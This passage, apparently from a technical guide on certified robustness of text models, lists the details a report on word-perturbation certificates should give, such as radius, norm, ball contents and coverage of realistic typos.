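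- Which positions can move, and whether they move together or one at a time.
- The radius, the norm and the stage of the network at which ε applies.
- The distance from each certified word to its nearest neighbour in the vocabulary, in the same norm and at the same stage.
- The number of other words in each ball, and preferably the words themselves, so that a reader can spot an antonym. An average could hide the fact that most balls are empty, so the share of empty balls is useful too.
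- Whether the result is a strict proof, holds with a stated level of confidence, or depends on an estimate.
- For any claim about a particular kind of edit, the share of a realistic sample of those edits that the certificates cover.

A developer may be able to set an upper limit on the last figure without measuring any distances. If 700 of 1,000 real typos in a sample change the number of tokens, the certificates can cover at most 30% of that sample.
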